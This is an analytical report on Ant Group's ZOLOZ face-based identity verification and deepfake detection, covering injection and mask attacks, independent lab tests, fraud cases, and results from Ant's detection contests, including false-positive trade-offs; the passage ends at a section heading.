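# Ant Group's deepfake detection and its ZOLOZ identity checks

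## How ZOLOZ checks a face, and how such checks are attacked

Ant Group is the Chinese company behind Alipay, one of the country's two dominant payment apps. Under the brand ZOLOZ, it also sells software that lets a bank or digital wallet verify a new customer's identity over a phone. The industry calls this eKYC, short for electronic "know your customer". The check relies on pictures of an identity document and a face, which makes it a target for deepfakes, meaning images, videos or voice recordings of a person made or altered with AI. Ant sells defences against deepfakes, runs public deepfake detection contests and publishes research on detectors.

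### The companies involved

ZOLOZ belongs to Ant Digital Technologies, Ant Group's technology subsidiary. It began as EyeVerify, a biometrics firm that Ant (then Ant Financial) bought in 2016 and renamed in 2017, according to *ZOLOZ*, a profile in the trade publication Biometric Update. In January 2021, the publication reported that Ant planned to sell EyeVerify because of American restrictions. Whether or not that sale went through, Ant kept the ZOLOZ business, now headquartered in Singapore. ZOLOZ serves over 100 million people in South and Southeast Asia, according to Biometric Update's *Ant Digital showcases Zoloz liveness, AI for fintech suite in Dubai*.

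Ant Group employs security researchers outside ZOLOZ, who test its products and write papers. Ant International is a payments company that began as Ant Group's overseas arm. Its brands include Antom, Bettr, WorldFirst and the cross-border payment service Alipay+, according to the Alipay+ website. Ant International has a separate research staff, and ZOLOZ products do not necessarily use the detectors described in that staff's papers.

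### One check, step by step

Real ID is the ZOLOZ product for customers the bank has never met. ZOLOZ's own documentation, *Product Introductions*, defines Real ID and the components around it in enough detail to follow a single check.

The customer first photographs an identity card or passport. Software reads the name, number and other details and looks for signs of forgery. If the document has a chip, the phone can also read the chip's data, which guards against imitation documents. The customer then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the portrait on the document. Face comparison generally works by turning each face into a long list of numbers and measuring how close the two lists are.

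A good photograph of the right person would also pass face matching, so the system needs liveness detection, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Active liveness detection asks for a movement, such as a blink or a turn of the head, while passive detection uses the images alone. The last step is the risk decision. The system applies the operator's rules to the results and to what is known about the device, the network and the transaction, then accepts the customer, refuses, or asks for further proof. Another ZOLOZ component, ID Network, searches older records of faces and devices for fraud carried out in batches.

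Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the phone takes the pictures and a trusted server verifies them. Its weakness is that the bank controls only the server, while the phone is held by the person being checked, who may be dishonest.

### In front of the lens and behind it

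In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images into the system in place of the camera's own.

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes an injection attack on a state platform unconnected with Ant. The suspects, who had operated since 2018, animated stolen photographs so that the faces nodded and blinked, which are movements that active liveness tests require. They submitted the video through a phone whose camera feed they had taken over. Prosecutors valued the false tax invoices at 500 million yuan (about 76 million US dollars).

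If a bank relied only on a detector that searches the picture for traces of AI, a good mask could get past it, because the camera is filming a solid object in real light without AI. An injected recording of the real customer, made earlier, could also get past it, because every part of the picture is genuine. Texture and movement may expose the mask. To catch the recording, the bank needs evidence about the camera and the device, because only the recording's route into the system is false. Device checks don't help against the mask, because nobody has tampered with the camera that films it.

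Phone makers can block part of that route. Ant founded the IIFAA, an alliance for trusted online identity, in 2015 with Alibaba, Huawei, ZTE and others, and it now has more than 300 members. *安全摄像头的探索与实践* ("Exploring and practising secure cameras") (Zhang, 2024), a presentation to the wider industry, discusses secure cameras as a defence against deepfake streams injected in real time.

### Measuring a detector

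Most detectors give each image a score for how suspicious it is, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Take ten images. The five fakes score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30; the five genuine ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fakes that the detector flags as fake. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold:

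| Threshold | Fakes flagged | TPR | Genuine images flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

A third measure, the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The fake has the higher score in 22 of the 5 × 5 = 25 possible pairs here, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88.

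The false positive rate often matters more to a bank than one would guess, because nearly all customers are honest. If a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% screens a million genuine applicants and a thousand fakes, it catches 990 fakes but also stops 10,000 real people, so only about one alarm in eleven is right. The share of fakes a detector catches is therefore of little use without its false positive rate.

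### ZOLOZ Deeper

Ant Digital Technologies launched ZOLOZ Deeper, its anti-deepfake product, on 17 April 2024. ZOLOZ had worked on deepfake algorithms since 2019, at first against photos, videos and masks held up to the camera. Li (2024) reported at the launch, in *蚂蚁数科发布反深伪产品 拦截“AI换脸”风险*, that Deeper is meant to counter injection attacks and animated still photographs. It is an extra layer on three ZOLOZ products, Real ID, Face Capture and Connect, and customers cannot buy it separately.

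The first part of Deeper works on the phone. It examines the state of the camera, the device and network, and the incoming images to establish that the face data are real and unaltered. While the customer goes through the check, deep-learning models analyse fleeting expressions, muscle texture and eye movements. Risk rules then combine the signals, and these rules can change as attacks change. The design fits the problem because the device checks address injection and the facial analysis can address both kinds of attack.

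How well Deeper works is harder to establish. Ant Group's Tianji Lab generated more than 300,000 samples for it and runs over 20,000 trial attacks a month, imitating more than a hundred kinds of forgery, but these figures reflect effort rather than accuracy. According to Li's report, the samples were used to train Deeper, so a good score on them would show little about how it handles new kinds of forgery. The only technique the report mentions for making them is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. GANs date from 2014, and diffusion models, a newer way of generating images, were already in wide use by the time of the launch.

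The company's only claim about results is that Deeper let through no deepfakes in its first month at a leading Indonesian bank. The claim does not include the number of attacks or the false positive rate. It is also unclear how anyone would have known about a deepfake that Deeper missed.

At the launch, ZOLOZ and the Ant Security Response Center, which collects reports of vulnerabilities, also offered rewards to outsiders who find flaws in Deeper. Li gives the prize pool as "over a million" without naming a currency. This is presumably yuan, or more than 140,000 US dollars. Biometric Update's *Zoloz enters the war on deepfakes with biometric detection software* calls it a "multi-million dollar" pool. Li's figure is more likely to be right because the Chinese source is closer to the original announcement.

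Ant Digital Technologies later described the steps surrounding these checks. The server opens each session with a short-lived token, the app inspects the device, and the images are sent encrypted, with hashes and timestamps that would reveal tampering in transit. The company says its software blocks virtual cameras and pre-recorded video, and that most users pass a quick basic check while riskier sessions get further checks. It gives no error rates for any of these measures.

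ZOLOZ has also expanded beyond face checks. With VideoVerify, customers read out a changing statement on video and respond to it. This is meant for cases, such as some large transfers, in which the customer's identity is right but they do not truly intend the payment. RealDoc, which ZOLOZ first showed in September 2025, checks for forged bank statements, pay slips, invoices and company records in over 100 languages. It inspects a file's metadata, compression patterns, digital signatures and timestamps, which may reveal that a document was made by AI even if the text reads perfectly. ZOLOZ says RealDoc reviews a document in 72 seconds, compared with ten minutes for a skilled analyst. Biometric Update's *Ant Group’s Zoloz unveils RealDoc tool to detect AI-generated documents* reports this as the company's claim. The claim does not cover how many forgeries either the software or the analyst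 would miss.

### What outside laboratories have tested

The best independent evidence on ZOLOZ comes from iBeta, an accredited American laboratory that tests products against ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for detecting presentation attacks. iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* describes three levels of testing. At Level 1, the testers need no expertise and may spend up to $30 on materials for a fake, and no attack may succeed. At Level 2, testers with some experience may spend up to $300 and use tools such as 3D printers and latex masks, and up to 1% of attacks may succeed. At Level 3, experienced attackers use hyper-realistic masks, and up to 5% may succeed. A pass means that the product conformed to the standard in the test. iBeta stopped calling this "certification" after an audit in 2019.

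ZOLOZ passed Level 1 in November 2025, when iBeta (2025) made 720 attempts and none succeeded. The Level 2 test took place between 15 April and 19 May 2026. Six volunteers enrolled their faces, and the testers tried each of five kinds of fake ten times per volunteer on each of two phones, a Samsung Galaxy S23 and an iPhone 15 Pro. iBeta (2026) reported that all 600 attempts failed.

Those 600 trials were not independent, because the testers repeated thirty combinations of person and fake. If they had been, we could say with 95% confidence that such attacks succeed less than about 0.5% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, but it is still a solid result for fakes of that price and quality. The letter does not give the rate at which ZOLOZ rejected the genuine volunteers, which is left to a fuller report. iBeta's rules allow up to 15%.

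Level 2 is also no longer the top of the field. The British company Yoti and its competitors Incode and Shufti Pro all passed Level 3 in the first four months of 2026, while iBeta listed no Level 3 letter for ZOLOZ between late 2021 and mid-July 2026. Many customers now "look at PAD Level 3 like it's the new Level 2", as iBeta's head of biometrics sales put it in Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, a sponsored post. (PAD is presentation attack detection. The speaker does, of course, sell the tests.)

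The larger gap is that none of these tests involved injection attacks, and neither letter mentions Deeper. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection and leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard, according to the scope in SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). iBeta began testing against it in 2026. ZOLOZ's rival iProov has already achieved the specification's "High" level in tests by another laboratory, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *iProov tech earns top rating for injection attack defence* (2026). No comparable result for ZOLOZ appears to be public, so buyers have to rely mainly on the company's own claims about how well Deeper stops these attacks.

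### When face checks failed

Alipay's face check has been publicly defeated at least once. In September 2019, after the face-swapping app ZAO became a craze in China, Alipay announced that no photograph, however realistic, could trick its face payments, and promised to repay any victim in full through an insurer (Zhu, 2019, *Alipay responds to risks of facial recognition payment*). According to China Daily, Alipay said that its hardware and software first determine whether a face comes from a photo, a video or a computer simulation, and that users must enter their password before they can switch on face payment.

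Three months later, staff of Kneron, an American AI company, used high-quality 3D masks to make purchases in Asian shops through the face-payment terminals of Alipay and its competitor WeChat. Kneron had an interest in the outcome because it was developing its own face recognition. It conceded that such fraud was unlikely to spread, since the masks came from specialist makers in Japan, but thought it was a danger to the rich and famous. Alipay did not respond to questions from Roberts (2019) for *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos*. EqualOcean's *3D Printed Masks are Fooling Facial Recognition on Alipay and WeChat Pay* reports that Alipay replied publicly on 18 December. Alipay said that it had asked Kneron for details and that Kneron had taken down its video without supplying any. It also renewed its promise of full compensation.

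A mask does not strictly contradict what Alipay had claimed about photographs, but it does show that a check can work against flat images and still fail against a solid object. In February 2020 ZOLOZ passed a Level 2 test that used latex masks made from moulds of volunteers' faces, and none of the roughly 210 attempts succeeded (iBeta, 2020). That test covered a login product on two iPhones, so it is not direct evidence about the shop terminals that Kneron had fooled.

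Chinese courts have since dealt with real thefts, but the published accounts of two prominent cases do not name the payment platforms, so we cannot attribute these thefts to failures at Alipay. In Changsha, a student used AI-made face videos to get past payment platforms' checks and helped steal over 50,000 yuan, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026).

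The Nanjing case is better documented. A man surnamed Fu obtained more than 1.95 million items of personal data and used face-swapping software to get into the accounts of 23 people. He changed the passwords and phone numbers for five of them and used one victim's card to buy two phones for a total of 15,996 yuan. In October 2024 a court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. In AI Incident Database's *Can “AI face-changing” bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025), prosecutors say Fu tried several payment platforms but got into only one because the others had stricter risk controls. The platform he got into had let anyone who passed the face scan change the account's password without a second proof of identity.

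## How Ant describes fraud with generative AI

Since 2024, Ant's staff have argued that generative AI makes identity fraud cheap and common, that defences need constant updating, and that AI is the best defence. They also say companies should share data and agree on standards. Different people in different parts of Ant made these claims, usually while presenting a product or a contest. Police, courts and regulators have since published enough information to test some of the claims.

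### How cheap, and how common

At the secure-camera presentation in May 2024, Zhang said that deepfake tools were getting easier to use. BestHub's *AIGC Era Trends in Next Generation Identity Recognition*, a copy of an Ant blog post, reports stronger claims from a talk at a Chinese trade fair. The speaker said that AI had "dramatically lowered the cost" of convincing fake identities and that deepfake attacks worldwide had risen tenfold since 2023. The speaker added that attackers now also fake the readings of a phone's gyroscope, which records how the phone turns. This makes sense for an injection attack, since a video with a shifting view looks suspicious if the gyroscope records no movement.

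The evidence on price supports Ant's description. In June 2026, police in Jiaozhou, Shandong province, broke up a group that had bought names, identity numbers and photographs for less than two dollars a person. The group used AI to make the photographs blink and turn their heads, then used virtual camera software to feed the videos into the identity checks of social media and short-video apps. It allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026). FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about security threats, also says in *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* that generative AI lets "even low-skill threat actors" make deepfakes.

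It is harder to say how common such attacks are. Tianyi Zhang, who runs risk management and cybersecurity at Ant International, told Fortune in August 2025 that in some markets "more than 70% of new enrollments may be deepfake attempts", and that the company had identified over 150 types of deepfake attack (Lim, 2025, *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes*). The article's headline omits the "may" and replaces "some markets" with "some firms".

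The "may" probably matters less than it seems. If the 70% is the share of applications that a detector flagged, and the detector caught every fake but also wrongly flagged one honest applicant in ten, two thirds of all applications would still be fake. "Some markets" is the bigger problem, because Zhang named neither the markets nor the period. The 70% is also a share of applications, not of people. A single gang like the one in Jiaozhou could bring a small wallet to 70% by using a script to submit 7,000 fakes in a month when 3,000 honest customers apply.

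Other published figures are far lower, mainly because they are shares of different things. *AI-driven identity fraud rises as deepfakes & injection attacks soar* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the identity company Entrust found deepfakes in 20% of biometric fraud attempts. Citigroup's *AI Deepfakes* (2025) gives an estimate for all fraud. *SA a hotbed for AI deepfake fraud, warns LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (Tredger, 2026) reports a forecast for 2026 by the market research firm Juniper Research.

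| Source | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Ant International, in Lim | over 70% | new enrolments in some unnamed markets |
| Entrust, in Mitchell | 20% | biometric fraud attempts |
| Citigroup | nearly 5% | all fraud attempts in 2024 |
| Juniper Research, in Tredger | 1% | failed identity checks in 2026 (forecast) |

All four could be true at once. They also all count attempts, so none of them tells us how often a deepfake works.

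### Successful fraud, and fraud by other means

Evidence of successful fraud has to come from police and courts, which report individual cases rather than rates. The clearest case of fraud against a bank comes from the Netherlands. A man opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names, using doctored images of his own face to pass the bank's selfie check, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The identity documents were real. He took some from social media and got others by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking interested people for a copy of their ID. A court convicted him in June 2026.

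The fraud therefore needed a trick, a stolen document and a deepfake. India's Ministry of Home Affairs described a similar sequence in June 2026, when it warned that criminals record people's faces during deceptive video calls and use the recordings to pass face, liveness and video identity checks. IANS's *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (2026) reports that the ministry advised people to lock their biometric profiles. The warning shows that a government takes the threat seriously, but it includes no count of cases.

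Fake identities do not always involve a deepfake. Forging a portrait does not require AI, although AI can help. In September 2026, Hong Kong police arrested 15 people over accounts opened online with forged portraits on identity cards. Three banks and an e-wallet operator had recorded 210 suspicious applications, and the group had laundered about HK$1.13 million (roughly US$145,000), according to 陳 (2026), in *犯罪集團用假身份證頭像開戶洗黑錢 警拘15人* ("Crime ring used fake ID-card portraits to open accounts and launder money"). The laundered money shows that at least some of the applications succeeded.

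The largest losses come from fooling people. One victim lost US$3.8 million after a Zoom call with a fake prime minister of Singapore (Beltran, 2026, *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise*). Fraudsters who used AI to impersonate others stole €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram, which McConvey (2026) classes as messaging fraud in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*. South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority also focuses on deepfake advertisements, impersonation and fake investments aimed at consumers (Malinga, 2026, *FSCA targets deepfakes in financial scams crackdown*).

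Much of this crime doesn't require a deepfake either. Hong Kong police recorded 3,766 phone scams in the first five months of 2026. In one crackdown, they arrested 61 people over 54 cases, most of which were "guess who I am" calls, in which the caller poses as someone the victim knows. Those cases cost the victims over HK$31 million (Yau, 2026, *Hong Kong police arrest 61 in crackdown on phone scams*).

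Ant is right that AI has made impersonation cheaper, but ZOLOZ's main product addresses only part of the resulting fraud. A selfie check at account opening doesn't protect the person on the Zoom call, who is a real customer sending money. VideoVerify, which questions the customer about a payment, comes closer to addressing the rest.

### Attack and defence in turn

At the launch of ZOLOZ Deeper in April 2024, ZOLOZ product director Tao Ye told Li that deepfakes keep improving as the defences do, and that the job was to stay ahead of them. In a July 2025 speech in Geneva, Jin Peng of Ant Group said that face recognition algorithms need updates "by the day" to counter and anticipate new forgeries, according to Li's report. Ant Digital Technologies advertises continuous rule updates for the same reason.

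The phrase "arms race" in Ant's publicity from that month comes from someone outside the company, Ma Huimin of the China Society of Image and Graphics. Ma used it in Business Wire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2025 Launched to Fight Bad AI* (2025), a press release for a contest that the society ran with Ant.

Organisations that don't sell detection tools make the same point. In *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, summarises a policy paper that says detection tools create a "back and forth war" with people who try to evade them.

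In the police cases, however, the Jiaozhou group used essentially the same method as the tax fraudsters who had started in 2018. Eight years later the method still worked, opening tens of thousands of accounts on major platforms. Attackers have no reason to invent new techniques while an old one still works somewhere. Daily updates matter most to companies that have already blocked the known methods, and many apparently have not.

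### Fighting AI with AI

The title of Ant's July 2025 press release includes the slogan "Fight Bad AI with Good AI". In November 2024, Ant International's chief executive, Yang Peng, said that detecting schemes such as deepfakes was at least as important as making payments more efficient. His company announced a tool against deepfakes in eKYC, two years in development, that "aims to intercept at a 99% success rate", according to Payment Expert's *Ant International joins fight against AI fraud with new anti-deepfake tool* (2024). The 99% figure is a target, given without a false positive rate. It is unclear whether the tool is connected to Deeper, which another part of Ant makes.

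In October 2025 Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), announced a second group of projects for its generative AI "sandbox", a supervised setting in which banks test new systems. "A.I. vs. A.I." was a theme, deepfake fraud was one of the targets, and Ant Digital Technologies joined as a technology partner, according to a company release carried by CybersecAsia (2025). A year later Ping An Digital Bank (2026) reported a detection accuracy of over 96% in the sandbox. *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* (Liang, 2026) reports that HSBC also tested fraud defences there.

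Ping An's system came from its partner OneConnect, so the result is no evidence about Ant's software, and it is little evidence about Ping An's. If half the test images were fake, a system with 96% accuracy could wrongly flag 8% of honest customers or miss 8% of the fakes. A regulator's sandbox gives a bank somewhere to test, but the accuracy figure still comes from the bank.

AI can also be used against fraud at different stages. IJCAI-ECAI's *DDL 2.0* (2026), the programme of a workshop at a large AI conference, calls safeguards inside the generating model the "first line of defense" and detection of finished content the "last line of defense". Ant Digital Technologies had released a dataset through the workshop's 2025 predecessor. For example, an image generator might refuse to put a stranger's face on a video. If that safeguard fails or the forger avoids it, a detector can still examine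 the finished video.

The first line of defense, safeguards built into the generator, is weak for a bank because it depends on the generator's maker, and criminals can pick a generator without safeguards. DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, has been open source since 2020, so anyone can run it on their own computer. Detection is more useful at a bank than on social media, where a fake may have spread widely before anybody checks it. A bank receives the selfie directly and can refuse the account before any harm occurs.

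The two lines also leave out the device checks that protect a bank against injection. The policy paper that ITU summarises has a "prevent, detect, respond" scheme, which also covers what happens afterwards.

Ant International uses the word "defence" broadly, as the measures Tianyi Zhang described to Fortune show. The company was investing in security and AI, building up specialist knowledge, and selling more AI products to other businesses. One of these products, the Alipay+ GenAI Cockpit, gives banks and payment apps risk assessments in real time. Ant International says the platform has over 100 recognition models and 600,000 "risk lexicons", but Lim reports these as protection against AI hallucinations and data risks, which are a different problem from fake faces. Another product, EasySafePay 360, was due to launch within months, using AI to manage transaction risk and refunding customers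 for transactions judged unauthorised, which helps victims even if no detector noticed the fake.

### Shared data and common standards

William Yao, chief technology officer of ZOLOZ, said in September 2024 that the company had put its "commercial experience in attack and defense" into the design and data of a public contest, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake competition results announced* (2024), a sponsored post. Ant Group has also released GenVideo, a collection of over a million videos for training detectors. It promised similar collections of images (WildFake) and speech (SpeechFake), according to BestHub's *Ant Group's AIGC Security Detection System Earns Top Rating*, which copies another Ant post. Researchers can use all of this, but it is different from sharing records of real attacks on customers. Those records would help other banks most, but sharing them would raise obvious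 privacy and security problems.

Jin Peng made Ant's case for cooperation at the UN's AI for Good summit in July 2025. ITU's programme lists him as deputy general manager of Ant Group's technology strategy and execution division, speaking in a session with TikTok, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and others. He described how attackers hack a camera to inject a fake face during eKYC, and which tools Ant uses to verify the image and the customer's other information. All the speakers said tools based on standards would play a key role, and called for companies, governments and standards bodies to work together. Press reports attribute percentages for fraud at Southeast Asian banks to the talk, but ITU's account has no figures. One percentage is for an "interception rate", which could refer to blocked criminals or customers.

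A separate report that month from the ITU, a UN agency, also called for robust standards against manipulated media and urged companies to use advanced detection tools, citing financial fraud among the dangers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UN report urges stronger measures to detect AI-driven deepfakes* (2025). The summit report explains why buyers need standards with the example of a car dealer who answers every question about speed, safety and fuel by insisting that the car is great. It says that people buying AI systems have to weigh "little more than marketing prose".

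Ant has done a fair amount of standards work. The IIFAA's specification for trusted identity runs on more than 1.6 billion devices from 43 phone brands, according to Zhang. AntTech's *Ant Group Showcases AI‑Driven Risk Control and Leads ITU‑SG17 Security Standard Development* reports that Ant also led an ITU standard on stronger identity authentication. BestHub's *ITU Approves Ant Group‑Led Interactive Intelligent Risk Control Standard* describes another, for systems that contact a customer when a payment looks suspicious. Ant says its own version, an automated caller launched in 2019, got an answer from 90% of elderly users and raised the rate of stopped transfers by 40%. That standard is meant to protect customers who are being tricked rather than to detect fake faces. ITU also runs a collaboration with two other standards bodies on the authenticity of images and recordings, but its report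 does not name Ant among the participants.

The call for standards would be more convincing if ZOLOZ published a result for CEN/TS 18099, which covers the attack that Jin Peng described in Geneva.

### Ant's interest and what it can see

Ant sells protection against the threat it describes, and often promotes it in the same paragraph. In a release for a trade show, Ant Digital Technologies (2025) called deepfakes a "growing global challenge" and within two sentences was describing the speed of ZOLOZ. The company's *Building Trust at Onboarding* opens with the acceleration of deepfakes and continues with its eKYC service. Ant's competitors do the same, so agreement among sellers is weak evidence that the danger is growing fast.

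The best reason to take Ant's figures seriously is that it sees attacks that outsiders cannot. A failed deepfake leaves no victim, so the attempt never reaches the police or the courts, and only the bank and its supplier have a record of it. ZOLOZ has a great many such records. One Malaysian client alone, TNG Digital, says on Ant Digital Technologies' website that it has used ZOLOZ to verify more than 16 million users. Ant also stands to lose money when fraud succeeds, because Alipay has promised to compensate victims of fraud in its face payments. It therefore has good reason to measure the problem accurately for its own use, even if it picks the most alarming numbers for its publicity.

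Those records do not show the fakes that passed every check, so Ant's figures are better evidence about which attacks people try, and how those attacks change, than about how many succeed. Even as a measure of attempts, Tianyi Zhang's 70% figure would be much more useful to outsiders if Ant International named the markets and months it covers and said how many of the suspected deepfakes its staff had confirmed.

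## What Ant's contests measured

Ant's fraud figures rest on private records, but the organisers of its contests publish the data and scoring rules, and many entrants publish their methods. The results show how well good detectors handled unseen forgeries, meaning fakes made by methods absent from their training data, which are a problem for any product of this kind. Outside teams built these detectors, so the results are not evidence of how well ZOLOZ Deeper works.

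### The 2024 challenge

Ant Group co-hosted the Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge in the summer of 2024, alongside the Inclusion conference in Shanghai. Ant Digital Technologies organised it, and more than 2,200 people from 26 countries took part, according to PR Newswire's *2024 Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024). It had two tracks, one for images and one for video with sound.

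*Inclusion 2024 · Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes MultiFF, a new dataset that the organisers built for the contest. The fake images come from 81 methods, including face swaps, animated photographs and wholly invented faces. The audio-video part combines 40 ways of faking the picture with 7 ways of faking the sound, which gives more than 100 combinations. The five older datasets in the paper's comparison each had at most 13 methods. MultiFF defines forgery broadly, though, and includes portraits that software has only sharpened or colourised, which matter less to a bank.

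Entrants could train only on the organisers' data, although they could start from general-purpose models. The test sets included types of forgery absent from the training and validation data. The organisers measured performance by AUC, and the final ranking weighted a hidden test set at 60%, a public one at 20% and a technical report at 20%.

The unseen forgeries made detection much less accurate. EfficientNet-B4, a standard image-recognition network used as a baseline, had an AUC of 0.994 on the validation images and 0.930 on the public test. This means it rated a genuine image as more suspicious than a fake in 0.6% of pairs on the validation images and 7% on the public test.

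JTGroup, the team that won the image track, tried to recreate this difficulty during training. Developers usually check a detector on a random sample of images held back from training, which is too easy a test because the sample contains the same types of forgery as the training images. JTGroup instead used software to sort the images into 20 clusters, roughly by type of forgery, and used the clusters to divide the data in seven ways. It trained one "expert" model on each division and averaged their predictions. The team also made extra training images by recolouring backgrounds and using the image generator Stable Diffusion.

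The combined system reached an AUC of 0.981 on the public test. EfficientNet-B4 trained with the new method reached 0.948, so only part of the gain came from that method. The rest came from using other networks and averaging several models.

### Catching fakes without stopping customers

An AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no bank could use because they would stop too many honest customers. Zhang and colleagues therefore also fixed the false positive rate at several levels and counted how many fakes each detector caught. These are their results for the top three audio-video teams on unseen types of forgery:

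| Team, in order of final rank | Caught at 10% FPR | At 5% FPR | At 2% FPR | At 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chuxiliyixiaosa | 53.4% | 37.5% | 22.9% | 15.5% |
| ShuKing | 41.3% | 34.3% | 27.2% | 22.8% |
| The Illusion Hunters | 16.0% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the winner missed more than five in six fakes. The third team caught 2.0% of them, compared with the 1% that flagging videos at random would have caught. Its detector analysed only the soundtrack, so it could not detect a false face paired with a genuine voice.

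The order of the top two teams also reverses as the false positive rate falls. The winner, which compared lip movements with the sound, was ahead at rates of 5% and above. ShuKing, which used a large pretrained video model, was ahead at 2% and below, so a bank that needed a rate that low would have done better with ShuKing's detector than with the winner's.

Suppose a bank runs a million checks, of which 1,000 are attacks by unseen methods. At a 1% false positive rate, the winning detector catches about 155 of the attacks, misses about 845, and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine users, so only about one in 65 of its alarms is correct.

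Zhang and colleagues conclude that a real service needs a false positive rate of 0.1% or even 0.01%, which would mean about 1,000 or 100 wrongly flagged users in this example. The group, which includes staff of a company that sells deepfake detection, adds that detectors at those rates do not yet catch enough fakes to be usable.

The example is pessimistic in assuming that every attacker uses a method new to the detector. The gang in Jiaozhou shows that old methods still work, and a bank can also check the camera and the device. But the contest's fakes were not designed to defeat a particular detector, as a determined attacker's would be.

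False alarms were a problem for images too. VisionRush, third in the image track, tested its detector on material from 21 image generators and face-swapping tools. The detector caught 99.0% of the 16,680 fakes but also flagged 5.1% of 15,000 genuine photographs as fake.

### Finding the forged part

A verdict of "fake" alone is hard for a customer to dispute or an investigator to use. Localisation adds some evidence by marking the altered part of an image or the altered seconds of a recording. Zhang and colleagues called its absence a weakness of the 2024 contest and promised to add it.

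The dataset that followed is DDL, short for deepfake detection and localization. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DDL* that it has more than 1.4 million fakes made by 80 methods. Nearly 1.2 million are images, each with a mask that marks the forged area. The remaining 230,000 are audio-video samples with the start and end of each forged segment marked. The generating software recorded these labels as it made the forgeries, which is more precise than asking people to find the alterations afterwards. Experts then checked all of the test set and a sample of the training set.

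Miao and colleagues, most of whom work at Ant Group, also limited the overlap between DDL's training and test sources. Only 21% of its test samples come from the same sources as its training samples, compared with 99% for the earlier dataset DF40 and 100% for two others. When sources overlap, a detector can score well by learning the quirks of a particular photo collection, which would not help it judge a stranger's selfie.

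People often quote a larger size for DDL. The first version of the abstract by Miao and colleagues gave 1.8 million forged samples and 75 methods. IJCAI, the AI conference that hosted the next contest, advertised "1.8M+ samples" and 88 techniques. The revised paper counts about 1.41 million fakes and 350,000 genuine items, so the 1.8 million roughly matches the real and fake samples together. The 88 is the sum of the contest's 61 image, 18 video and 9 audio methods.

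According to the paper, Ant Digital Technologies also added DDL to its platform for detecting AI-made content, and "online A/B testing" then showed over 95% accuracy on 80 types of attack. An A/B test normally compares two versions of a system on live traffic, but the paper gives no score for the other version and no false positive rate. Without those, the 95% means little, because if one check in a thousand is an attack, software that accepts everybody is 99.9% accurate. The 80 types are presumably the 80 methods in DDL, in which case the test did not cover forgery methods outside that dataset.

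The 2025 IJCAI contest gives better evidence, because the entrants' papers explain how they got their scores. Image masks are usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the detector's mask and the true mask, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1. If each mask covers 100 squares and they share 80, they cover 120 in total, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67.

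Loupe, a system from a team at China Telecom and several universities, won the image track. It classifies both the whole image and small patches of it. The patch results form a rough map of the forgery, which helps a second component draw a precise mask. *Loupe* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.947 and an IoU of 0.880 on the validation images.

On the test images, which included some unseen forgeries, Loupe's AUC was 0.963, so it did not drop as the 2024 baseline's did. However, its masks became less accurate at marking the forged areas. The paper gives the test IoU as 0.756 in one place and 0.819 in another, apparently because somebody swapped it with the F1 score, another measure of overlap. The IoU is probably 0.756, since a mask's F1 score cannot be lower than its IoU. The paper doesn't report a detection rate at a low false positive rate, so we cannot repeat the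 bank calculation for Loupe.

An entry in the audio-video track shows why unseen forgeries are hard to detect. *Multi-modal Deepfake Detection and Localization with FPN-Transformer* (Zheng, Suo and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.754 on a measure that averages the AUC with a score for finding the forged seconds. The model earned that score after three passes through the training data, but its score fell to 0.659 after 15 passes and 0.600 after 95. With more training, it seems to have increasingly learned patterns specific to particular forgery tools instead of signs that forgeries share.

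The best score is slightly inflated because the team tried 22 settings and reported the one that did best on the test set. A bank can't choose its settings that way, since it doesn't have next year's forgeries to use in deciding when to stop training.

### Scoring an explanation

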